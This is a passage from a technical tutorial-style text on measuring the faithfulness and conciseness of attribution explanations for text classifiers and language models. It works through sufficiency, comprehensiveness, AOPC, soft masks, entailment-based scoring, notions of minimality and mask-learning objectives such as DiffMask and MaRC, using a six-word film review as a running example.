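where f is the probability of the label that the model predicted on the full text, whether or not that label is correct. (DeYoung and colleagues call the first measure "sufficiency".) A faithful mask should have a small sufficiency gap, because the selected tokens alone nearly reproduce the output, and a large comprehensiveness, because the output falls without them. For the review "The plot was dull and boring", three masks score as follows:

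| Mask R | f(R) | f(N without R) | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dull} | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| {dull, boring} | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| {plot} | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |

Because "dull" and "boring" are redundant, {dull} scores almost perfectly on the sufficiency gap but very poorly on comprehensiveness, so computing only one of the two would be misleading. The pair {dull, boring} gets the best possible value on both measures. {plot} correctly gets the worst value on both, because this classifier doesn't use the word.

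A mask can also have both a large sufficiency gap and high comprehensiveness. In Camburu and colleagues' beer-review model, keeping only "Tastes" eliminates the whole score, and so does removing only that word.

The comprehensiveness of R is the sufficiency gap of all the other words, so it measures how badly those words would do as an explanation. So {plot} and its complement, the five remaining words, have the same two values in swapped order. Neither measure penalises a mask for its size, so selecting the whole review also scores 0 and 0.45.

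The sufficiency gap can be negative, so a lower gap is not always better. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was dull but the cast was superb" a 0.60 probability of "negative" and gives "dull" alone 0.90. The gap for {dull} is −0.30. That is lower than 0, but a mask that moves the output from 0.60 to 0.90 has not preserved it. To measure whether a mask reproduces the output, evaluators should use the absolute difference.

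Some papers reverse the direction of these scores, so a sufficiency of 0.05 can be good in one paper and bad in another. The *ReAGent* paper (2024) defines sufficiency as 1 − max(0, f(N) − f(R)), so {dull} scores 0.95 and higher is better. The formula also treats a negative gap as zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reverses both measures. It defines sufficiency as how much of the output is preserved when only the selected sentences remain, and comprehensiveness as how much is preserved without them, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

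### Ranked scores and perturbation curves

Most attribution methods give every token a score, so the evaluator has to choose how many top-ranked tokens count as the explanation. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that evaluation scores are not comparable across datasets when this number differs between them. DeYoung and colleagues address this by computing each measure at several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and averaging the results. The average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

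Percentages work poorly on short texts. In a six-word review, rounding up, those five cut-offs select 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 words, so the top-ranked word alone determines three fifths of the score. Going through the ranking one token at a time avoids this. A deletion curve plots the output as the top-ranked tokens disappear, and an insertion curve plots it as they return to an empty text. If a method ranks "dull" first, "boring" second and the other four words after them, the curves are:

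| Number of top-ranked words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after deleting them | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output after inserting them | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give the AOPC of the deletion curve for a single text as

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_{k=1..L} [f(N) − f(N without the top k tokens)]

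where L is the largest number of tokens deleted. The drops in the example are 0.05 for one word and 0.45 for every number from two to six. With L = 6, the AOPC is (0.05 + 5 × 0.45)/7, or 0.33. With L = 2, it is 0.50/3, or 0.17. The ranking is the same in both cases, so an AOPC without its L is uninterpretable.

Readers also need to check whether a large or a small area under a curve is good, because this depends on what the curve plots. When it plots the probability of the label, a good ranking makes the deletion curve fall fast, so a small area is good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* instead plots how often the predicted label has flipped, in steps of 5% of the tokens, so a large area is good for deletion and a small one is good for insertion. Flips are easier to interpret than probabilities but less sensitive. In a two-label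 task, for example, deleting a word can lower the predicted label's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without causing a flip.

Deleting the top tokens first tests only the top of the ranking. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* also deletes from the bottom. It has Llama 3.1-8B answer 350 questions about short passages and ranks the tokens of each passage by influence. It then blocks attention to 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the tokens, starting with either the most or the least influential. At each step, it compares the new answer with the original, for instance by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. It divides each value by the value at 0%, so that every curve starts at 1. It then joins the points with straight lines and divides the area underneath by the width of the range, 20%. The score is the result for the least-influential-first curve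 minus the result for the most-influential-first curve.

We can apply the same steps to the six-word review, deleting up to three words. Dividing the outputs by 0.95 gives 1, 0.947, 0.526 and 0.526 for the most-influential-first curve. The averages of neighbouring points are 0.974, 0.737 and 0.526, and the area is their mean, 0.746. Deleting the three least influential words first doesn't change the output, so the area under that curve is 1 and the difference is 0.254. A ranking unrelated to the model should have an expected difference of zero. In the paper, the difference for two independent random orders was −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.011.

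Comparing two methods from the same experiment shows what the second curve adds. Attention Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers, while AtMan suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect on the output. When the most influential tokens were deleted first, the ROUGE-L area was 0.783 for AtMan and 0.823 for Rollout, so AtMan seems better at finding important tokens. But deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first also did more damage for AtMan, with an area of 0.838 against 0.906 for Rollout. The difference between the curves was larger for Rollout (0.082) than for AtMan (0.055), which reverses the ranking from the first curve, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that Rollout is better.

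Both curves are measured with the same number of tokens deleted, so subtracting one from the other also cancels part of the damage that any gap in a text would cause, but not all of it. The sign of the difference depends on the output measure. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, rises as the model loses evidence, so better methods have more negative differences on this measure.

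### Comparing scores across models

Researchers have also used these scores to compare models. They apply one attribution method to two classifiers and call the one with the higher average score more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues tested this practice on eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. They ranked tokens with integrated gradients, a method that accumulates the model's gradients along a path from a zero vector to the real input. They replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, highest-ranked first, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens replaced, and a text whose label never changes counts as 0% fidelity.

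On a dataset of toxic comments from Wikipedia, BERT and RoBERTa classified about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7. Fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa, mainly because RoBERTa never changed its label on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

Dividing each model's overall score by the share of comments that changed label gives the average fidelity on those comments. For RoBERTa, 11.8% divided by 14% is about 84%, which means that the label changed after roughly 16% of the tokens were removed. For BERT, 30.4% divided by 91% is about 33%, which means that the label changed after about two thirds of the tokens were removed. On the comments that changed label, RoBERTa's explanations therefore look much better than BERT's, the opposite of what the overall scores suggest.

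The likely explanation is that about 91% of the comments in the validation set are not toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic. A model that keeps its label as words are removed from such a comment is arguably right, and Crothers and colleagues suggest reading RoBERTa's low score as resilience. When BERT changes its label after two thirds of an inoffensive comment is removed, it is probably reacting to the strange text that remains.

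A prediction's probability can also recover as more words are masked. In a film review containing the words "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three top-ranked words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%. That ranking would do poorly on both the label-change score and the AOPC, even though its top three words were the ones whose masking lowered the probability most. Crothers and colleagues conclude that these scores can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models.

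*Normalized AOPC* (2024) similarly shows, with toy models, that the highest and lowest AOPC any ranking can reach depend on the model. In the running example with L = 6, the best ranking puts both adjectives first and scores 0.33. The worst puts them last and scores (0.05 + 0.45)/7, or 0.07. A second classifier might give the review 0.95, then 0.90 when one adjective is left and 0.80 when neither is, because it is biased towards "negative". Its best possible ranking scores only (0.05 + 5 × 0.15)/7, or 0.11. A mediocre ranking for the first classifier, with two irrelevant words ahead of the adjectives, scores 0.20, nearly twice as much as the second classifier's best.

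*Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each model's AOPC scores so that its worst ranking gets 0 and its best gets 1. The mediocre ranking then gets 0.5 and the perfect one gets 1. Finding the worst and best rankings takes a lot of computation. Six words have 720 orders, and the number grows so fast that trying every order is impossible for most real texts. The paper gives this as a reason to look for faster measures.

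Each drop can be normalised by dividing it by f(N) − f(∅), the drop from hiding everything. This takes only one extra run of the model. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses measures normalised in a similar way and credits them to Carton and co-workers. For {dull}, the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and the normalised sufficiency, for which higher is now better, is 1 − 0.05/0.45, or 0.89. Dividing the drops in the AOPC by the same quantity gives scores of 0.73 and 0.76 for the two perfect rankings and 0.44 for the mediocre one, which is close to a fair comparison.

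This correction is unstable when the output on an empty text is close to the output on the full one, because the denominator is then close to zero and small fluctuations produce huge scores. It also adjusts only for the endpoints of the curve, while the trouble in the toxicity experiment came largely from how the models behaved between them. Normalised scores are safer than raw ones for comparing models, but a difference between two models' scores can still come from how they process damaged text.

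### Hiding words in proportion to their scores

The measures so far either keep a token or hide it, so tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 count the same once both are selected. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed using the scores themselves. Its soft measures randomly hide parts of each token. A higher score makes those parts more likely to be kept when testing sufficiency and more likely to be hidden when testing comprehensiveness.

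*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives a version for large language models. Each token i has a score s_i between 0 and 1. For each random draw, the token's embedding x_i becomes

x′_i = e_i · x_i

where e_i is 1 with probability s_i and 0 otherwise. To test comprehensiveness, e_i is 1 with probability 1 − s_i instead. The evaluator then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

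H(P, P′) = (1/√2) · √( Σ_v (√p_v − √p′_v)² )

The sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. How large a given distance is depends on how much there was to lose, so the final step divides by H₀, the distance when every embedding is zero:

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

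NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. H_keep is the distance after keeping tokens according to their scores, and H_remove is the distance after removing them. Higher values of NS and NC are better.

Suppose that the classifier in the running example has only two labels and that replacing a word's vector with zeros has the same effect as hiding the word. The classifier assigns the labels probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) with the full text, (0.90, 0.10) with one adjective, and (0.50, 0.50) with neither. The Hellinger distance from the full-text prediction is 0.068 with one adjective and 0.391 with neither, so H₀ = 0.391. If a method gives "dull" a score of 1 and every other word 0, the masking is not random. Soft-NS is then (0.391 − 0.068)/0.391, or 0.83, and Soft-NC is 0.068/0.391, or 0.17.

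If the method gives "dull" 0.8, "boring" 0.5 and the other words 0, both adjectives are kept with probability 0.4, exactly one with probability 0.5, and neither with probability 0.1. The expected distance is 0.5 × 0.068 + 0.1 × 0.391, or 0.073, so Soft-NS is 0.81.

The soft measures were meant to reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. In the original version, a token usually keeps part of its vector, which may be less disruptive than losing all of it. In the version above, however, a token's vector either stays whole or becomes zero, so every draw is an ordinary hard mask. Averaging over many draws does not make any of the masked inputs more natural. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* acknowledges that the altered inputs may still differ from real text.

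The Hellinger distance also ignores the direction of a change. If removing a word that counted against "negative" raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the distance is 0.089, which is more than the 0.068 for removing "dull", which lowers the probability to 0.90. Ordinary comprehensiveness would be −0.04 for the first word and 0.05 for "dull". *ReAGent* avoids this problem by using the drop in the predicted token's probability and counting a rise as zero, but it ignores changes to all the other tokens. The Hellinger version is suited to testing whether the output changed at all, while the *ReAGent* version is closer to measuring what supported the prediction.

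*Noiser* (2025) sums Soft-NS and Soft-NC to get a single faithfulness score, which loses the distinction between sufficiency and necessity. {dull} is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, and it gets 0.83 + 0.17 = 1. "Tastes", in the beer review, is necessary but insufficient. It would get 0 for sufficiency and 1 for comprehensiveness, which also sum to 1.

### Methods that keep more words score higher

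A token's score is also the probability of keeping it, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. Suppose a method gives every word in the review a score of 0.9. This explains nothing, because it ranks no word above any other. But the probability of keeping both adjectives is 0.81, and the method's Soft-NS is 0.96, well above the 0.81 for the method that picked out the right two words. On average, the uniform method keeps 5.4 words and the other keeps 1.3.

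*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this bias in practice, using film reviews from IMDb and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Four gradient-based methods with sparse scores | 18–21 | 0.086–0.089 | 0.005–0.006 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
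| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Value Zeroing scores tokens by the effect of zeroing their representations inside the model. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients and attention. On Soft-NS, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which should not happen with a sound measure of faithfulness.

The number of words kept only partly explains these results. Grad-ELLM keeps fewer words than random scores do but gets a higher Soft-NS. Attention weights keep almost as many words as the gradient-based methods but score much lower. The paper describes the bias as affecting both measures, but the table shows it only for Soft-NS. In the six-word review, Soft-NC is inflated too, at 0.84 for the useless method and 0.49 for the useful one. Perhaps this didn't happen on IMDb because a long review contains so much evidence that plenty remains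 after 80 words are removed at random.

The paper's correction compares methods at the same retaining probability, π, the expected share of tokens kept. It raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores have a mean of π:

(1/m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04 have a mean of 0.40. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.57. An α above 1 lowers the scores instead. A computer can find the right α by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The order of the tokens never changes.

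In the six-word review, the useful method's scores average 1.3/6, or 0.22. Raising the useless method's scores of 0.9 to the power 14.5 lowers their mean to the same value. The useless method's Soft-NS then drops from 0.96 to 0.33, while the useful method's stays at 0.81.

No single π suits every purpose, so the paper tests 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95, averages 15 random masks at each, and reports the area under the curve. This takes 285 masked runs per text for each measure. The curve is more informative than its area. A high Soft-NS at a small π means that a few tokens carry enough evidence, while a high Soft-NC across the range means that the scores cover the evidence broadly. In these experiments, attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. The paper leaves open whether this is because the model needs that much context to do the task or because the methods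 rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

The correction does not work for hard masks. Any positive power of 0 is 0 and any power of 1 is 1, so a hard mask keeps the same tokens whatever α is. For example, a mask that selects two words out of six always has a retaining probability π of one third. The correction is also limited for soft masks with many exact zeros, because π cannot exceed the share of tokens with non-zero scores. Comparing hard masks fairly requires them all to select the same number of tokens.

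The correction also equalises only the mean. Adding 0.16 to each of the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04 gives 0.97, 0.52 and 0.20. Their mean is about the same as if we had taken square roots instead, but the two versions could get different results. The measure therefore still depends on how a method spreads its scores and how it orders the tokens. The paper considers this desirable because scores that work well as probabilities of keeping a token are more informative than a ranking alone. In its experiments, random scores were the most evenly spread but did poorly overall, so spreading scores widely is not enough to do well.

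Another problem is that dividing by H₀ lets Soft-NC exceed 1, because zeroing some of a text's vectors can move the output further than zeroing all of them. For one of the paper's two main models, the area under the Soft-NC curve was between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but between 0.29 and 0.81 on the other four datasets. BoolQ therefore dominates that model's average, and a different method would rank first without it. It is safer to look at each dataset separately before trusting an average of Soft-NC.

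The result also depends on whether the evaluator lets the model recompute its attention or holds it fixed. With attention fixed, several methods consistently beat raw attention weights, so some heavily attended words have little effect on the output. But fixing attention does not make the measure reliable. On SST-2, random scores, with an area of 1.03, had a higher Soft-NC than six of the eight attribution methods for one model.

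### Scoring generated text by entailment

When a model writes several sentences, the next-token probabilities at one position describe only a small part of the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* therefore repeats its test at every fifth generated token and averages the results. The method still requires access to the model's probabilities and penalises paraphrases.

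*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* compares the texts themselves. Its main test uses biographical facts from the WikiBio collection, rewritten as short sentences. A language model turns the facts into a biography, and the evaluator picks one sentence as the target. An attribution method selects the facts to which it attributes that sentence. The language model then writes two new biographies, one from the selected facts and one from the rest.

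A separate model trained to judge entailment reads each new biography and scores whether the target sentence follows from it. Such models normally choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. The paper drops neutral and computes

score = exp(z_ent) / (exp(z_ent) + exp(z_con))

from the logits for the other two. The score for the biography written from the selected facts is the sufficiency, and the score for the other biography is the comprehensiveness. The paper subtracts the second from the first to get a "faithfulness gap", averaged over three random seeds.

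In DeYoung and colleagues' terms, this gap is comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap, because the output on the full prompt cancels out. It therefore has the same weakness as the sum in *Noiser*. In the film review, {dull} would get 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, as would any word that is completely necessary but completely insufficient.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's own method, ESCI, had a sufficiency of 0.620 and a comprehensiveness of 0.512, for a gap of 0.108. Random selection had 0.408 and 0.652, for a gap of −0.244. This gap is negative partly because the random baseline concentrates its scores on few sentences, so little information is preserved by keeping them or lost by removing them. The study did not hold the number of selected sentences constant, so the problem of retained information applies here too.

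The paper also scored the same selections in two other ways. One takes the highest cosine similarity between the target and any sentence of the new biography, which measures how close they are in meaning according to an embedding model. The other uses the log-probability of the target sentence, rescaled so that an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt 1. For Gemma-2-9B-It, the gaps were:

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
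|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own account of which facts mattered | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered prompts. String matching selects the facts whose wording overlaps most with the target sentence. Gemma's own account ranks first under entailment but would be almost useless by the other two measures. Under log-probability, string matching ranks first by a wide margin.

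The paper treats entailment as its gold standard and argues that the other measures reward copied wording. It also argues that log-probability favours methods built on log-probabilities. That is a fair objection to LIME's standard form, but string matching doesn't use log-probabilities. The model was told to write the biography strictly from the facts, so a fact that shares its wording with the target sentence is quite likely to be its source. The paper also uses string matching as an approximate ground truth on this dataset. If that approximation is reasonable, a measure that ranks string matching below ESCI needs more justification than the paper gives.

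Dropping the neutral option may cause the problem. Suppose the target gives a person's birthplace and the new biography doesn't mention it. The right judgement is neutral. If the logits are 5 for neutral, −2 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, the formula gives 0.27. Swapping the last two gives 0.73. Both scores come from options to which the entailment model assigned almost no probability.

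The results suggest that this matters. The paper selects every sentence with a score above zero, and attention weights are almost always above zero, so attention-based methods should select the entire prompt. Removing their selection would then leave no facts. For Gemma, the entailment score after removal was 0.859 for both attention-based methods, higher than the 0.800 for keeping only ESCI's selection. If the prompt was empty, the entailment model rated the target sentence as better supported by a biography written without any facts than by one written from the facts ESCI selected. The paper attributes high scores after removal to models' ability to write plausible text from memory, which may contribute. Scoring neutral as a failure to support the target, and reporting the score for an empty prompt alongside the others, would help to separate the two causes.

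## Measuring conciseness and weighing it against faithfulness

The sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness don't penalise a mask for its size, so an evaluator also needs to measure how much of the text the mask keeps. This is easier than deciding how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter mask. In methods that learn masks, a constant in the training objective usually sets this trade-off, and readers of the explanation never see that constant.

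### Counting what a mask keeps

The conciseness of a hard mask is the number of tokens it selects, or that number divided by the length of the text. The mask {dull, boring} selects two words, a third of the review. In a 200-word review, the same two words would be 1%. It makes sense to report both measures, because the count is a better guide to how long the explanation takes to read, while the share shows how far the mask narrowed the text down. Both depend on whether the unit is words or tokens, since a rare name can be one word but five tokens.

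For a soft mask, the evaluator can add up the mask values or count those above zero. If "dull" has a value of 1 and every other word has 0, both methods give a size of 1. If each of the six words has a value of 1/6, the sum is still 1, but the count is 6 because the model receives a little of every word. This is why De Cao and colleagues use the count. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the retaining probability from the previous section.

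Many attribution methods produce scores that are not mask values, so their sum has no meaning as a size. Two measures of concentration can help here, if the scores are non-negative. The first is entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i · ln p_i, where p_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j

Here s_i is the score of token i. The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is an effective number of tokens: it equals 2 when two tokens share the total score equally. The other is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

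G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n · Σ_i s_i)

It is 0 when all n tokens have the same score and approaches 1 when a single token in a long text has everything. For the six-word review, the measures compare as follows:

| Scores | Sum | Number above zero | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on "dull" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 on "dull" and on "boring" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 on "dull", 0.5 on "boring" | 1.3 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
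| 0.9 on every word | 5.4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 on every word | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Entropy and the Gini index ignore the scale of the scores, so the last two rows get the same values. This is useful for comparing methods whose scores have different units, but it hides how much of the text a soft mask keeps. For a hard mask, the effective number is the number of selected tokens and the Gini index is 1 minus their share, so neither adds any information. The Gini index also rises with the length of the text: selecting two words out of 100 gives 0.98. A method that puts its whole score on "The" gets the best possible value on all of these measures, because none of them involves the model.

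Contiguity needs a separate count, the number of unbroken spans. The mask {dull, boring} has two spans because "and" separates the words. Adding "and" gives a single phrase, which is easier to read but one word longer. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that an explanation should include a word's context even when that context contains no "not", because it is needed to confirm the absence. The same argument would justify including the rest of the sentence, so it sets no obvious limit on length. Contiguity mainly affects readability, because if the model does rely on a "not", hiding it will change the output, and masks that include it will already score better on the ordinary faithfulness measures.

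### What "minimal" can mean

Papers often call a mask minimal without saying in what sense. In the weakest sense, which software testers call 1-minimal, removing any single token makes the mask insufficient. A stricter sense, subset-minimal, requires that no smaller subset of the mask's tokens is sufficient. The strictest sense requires that no other sufficient mask for the same text has fewer tokens.

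Suppose a classifier labels "Fun, not bad" positive, "not bad" neutral, and both "Fun, bad" and "Fun, not" negative. Removing any one word changes the label, so the full text is 1-minimal. But "Fun" alone is positive, so the full text is not subset-minimal. A procedure that removes one word at a time would not find "Fun".

Another classifier labels "Warm, funny, superb" positive, and either "superb" alone or "warm" and "funny" together would be enough for that label. The set {warm, funny} is subset-minimal because neither word is enough alone, but {superb} is smaller.

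The difference between these senses matters because they require very different amounts of computation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes a simple procedure that starts with every feature and goes through them in some order, dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. For 100 tokens, that takes 100 tests. The result depends on the order. In the second example, trying to drop "warm" first leads to {superb}, and trying to drop "superb" first leads to {warm, funny}. The paper also proves that the number of subset-minimal masks can grow exponentially with the length of the input, so the mask a procedure returns may be an arbitrary choice among many.

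One pass is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal mask only if adding words never makes a sufficient mask insufficient. The "Fun, not bad" example breaks this condition, and real classifiers often will too. When it fails, even reaching a 1-minimal mask may take several passes, because a word needed early on can become removable once others are removed. In the worst case, each pass removes only one word, so 100 tokens require 5,050 tests.

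Finding a subset-minimal mask can be much harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that when sufficiency is averaged over replacement values drawn from a dataset, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a mask for every neural network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input's size.

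Finding the smallest sufficient mask is hard even with a fixed replacement, such as a mask token. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units. For a text with n features, guaranteeing a mask at most n^(1−ε) times the smallest size is also NP-hard for any ε above 0, and for small ε that guarantee is hardly better than returning the whole text. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) requires the prediction to hold whatever values the hidden features take, which puts the problem in a class believed to be harder. The same paper shows that the problem is easy for a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features, because checking the k most important features is enough to tell whether any mask of size k is sufficient.

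These are worst-case results, and short explanations can often be found in practice. Testing every token and every pair of tokens in a 100-token text takes 5,050 model runs. Testing every triple takes another 161,700, which is feasible for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

Learning a mask avoids the search but often fails to find the smallest mask. De Cao and colleagues compared their method, DiffMask, with exact search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words, using a small sentiment classifier. They optimised the mask for each sentence separately, without amortisation. DiffMask found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, and an alternative optimiser, REINFORCE, found one for 9%. A paper that calls its learned masks "minimal" should therefore report how it checked this.

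### How objectives set the balance

DiffMask minimises the size of the mask subject to a limit on how much the output may change:

minimise the number of mask values above 0, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

Here y is the model's output on the full text, ŷ is its output on the masked text, and D measures how much they differ. In experiments on real tasks, De Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c y_c · ln(y_c/ŷ_c), which is 0 when the two outputs are identical. Training replaces the strict limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the divergence exceeds m and falls otherwise. A count changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no gradient, so DiffMask draws mask values at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, and minimises the expected count.

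The margin m determines the explanation. In the running example, the divergence is 0.017 with one adjective and 0.495 with neither. The smallest permitted mask is therefore {dull, boring} with m = 0.01, either adjective alone with m = 0.1, and the empty mask with m = 0.5. De Cao and colleagues used 0.5 for their BERT sentiment classifier and 1 for question answering. Those margins may have been stricter for their models than for this one, but a margin that looks small can still permit a reversed prediction. Moving from probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) has a divergence of only 0.08.

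The alternative is to charge for size at a fixed rate and minimise the total. Suppose each selected word costs 0.1. We can add this charge to the sufficiency gap alone, or to the sufficiency gap minus comprehensiveness:

| Mask | Charge for size | Gap + charge | Gap − comprehensiveness + charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| {dull} or {boring} | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.10 |
| {dull, boring} | 0.20 | 0.20 | **−0.25** |
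| {dull, and, boring} | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

When the gap is the only measure of faithfulness, the best mask has one adjective, because adding the second would reduce the gap by 0.05 but increase the size penalty by 0.10. When comprehensiveness is also subtracted, the best mask is {dull, boring}, because the output falls to chance only if both adjectives are hidden.

The best mask depends on the length penalty. If only the gap counts, the best mask has two words when the penalty is below 0.05, one when it is between 0.05 and 0.40, and none above that. If comprehensiveness counts too, the best mask has two words up to a penalty of 0.45 and none above that, so a single adjective is never best.

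MaRC, the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, is of this kind. It minimises

−log p(x̃) + log p(x̃ᶜ) + α · (mean of λ)² − β · (mean of ln σ)

where p is the probability of the label, x̃ is the masked input, and x̃ᶜ is its complement, which keeps what the mask hides and hides what it keeps. The first term rewards sufficiency. The second rewards removing the evidence from the complement, which corresponds to comprehensiveness. The third charges for size and, because of the square, charges more for each extra word as the mask grows.

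The last term favours contiguity. Each word i has a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and its weight spreads to its neighbours:

λ_j = sigmoid( Σ_i w_i · exp(−(i − j)²/σ_i) )

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose "dull" and "boring" each have a weight of 4 and a width of 1, and the other words have a weight of 0. Each adjective adds 4 · e^(−1), or 1.47, to the total for "and". The mask value of "and" is therefore sigmoid(2.94), or 0.95, even though its own weight is 0. The last term of the objective rewards larger widths, which spread the weights further. The optimiser can still produce a sharp boundary where the gain in the other terms exceeds the loss in this one.

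The smoothness term acts like a penalty per span added to the table above. If that penalty exceeds the 0.1 penalty per word, {dull, and, boring} scores better than {dull, boring}, even though this classifier doesn't use "and". A reader who sees "and" in the explanation can't tell whether the model used it or the smoothness term added it.

Attributive Masking Learning (AML), by Barkan and colleagues, also tests the mask and its complement, but trains an explainer network to predict the mask. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is small when the masked input reproduces the original prediction, and the second is small when the complement does not. The third is the average of −log(1 − λ_j) over the tokens, which penalizes larger masks.

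This penalty is 0.69 for a mask value of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.9, and infinite for 1. Three tokens at 0.5 therefore add less to the penalty than one token at 0.9, so the term favours spreading small values over many tokens. DiffMask's count favours concentrating the mask on a few tokens, because a token adds as much at 0.1 as at 1. Barkan and colleagues report that adding up the mask values worked about as well in their initial experiments. Even so, rounding a soft mask trained with a penalty like AML's may change it a great deal.

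AML chooses the weights of the three terms automatically, separately for each dataset and evaluation metric. An explanation tuned for sufficiency can therefore differ from one tuned for comprehensiveness, even for the same model and text. Barkan and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one if the user knows which question they want answered. But AML's best scores on the two measures may come from different masks.

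Barkan and colleagues tested each term by removing it, using DistilBERT on a dataset of emotional messages. With tuning on each input, dropping the complement term lowered comprehensiveness from 0.71 to 0.67 and left the sufficiency gap at 0.01. Dropping the prediction term raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.02 and left comprehensiveness at 0.71. Without tuning on each input, dropping the prediction term improved comprehensiveness from 0.57 to 0.59. They call optimising both terms together crucial, which is a strong word for such small differences.

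### MaRC on film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT classifier of film reviews. They compared it with other attribution methods on faithfulness and on agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked. The table below shows selected results, with the last four rows showing MaRC with one component left out.

| Method | Word F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
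|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients (one version) | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without noise | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |
| MaRC without the size term | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| MaRC without the smoothness term | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
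| MaRC without the complement term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |

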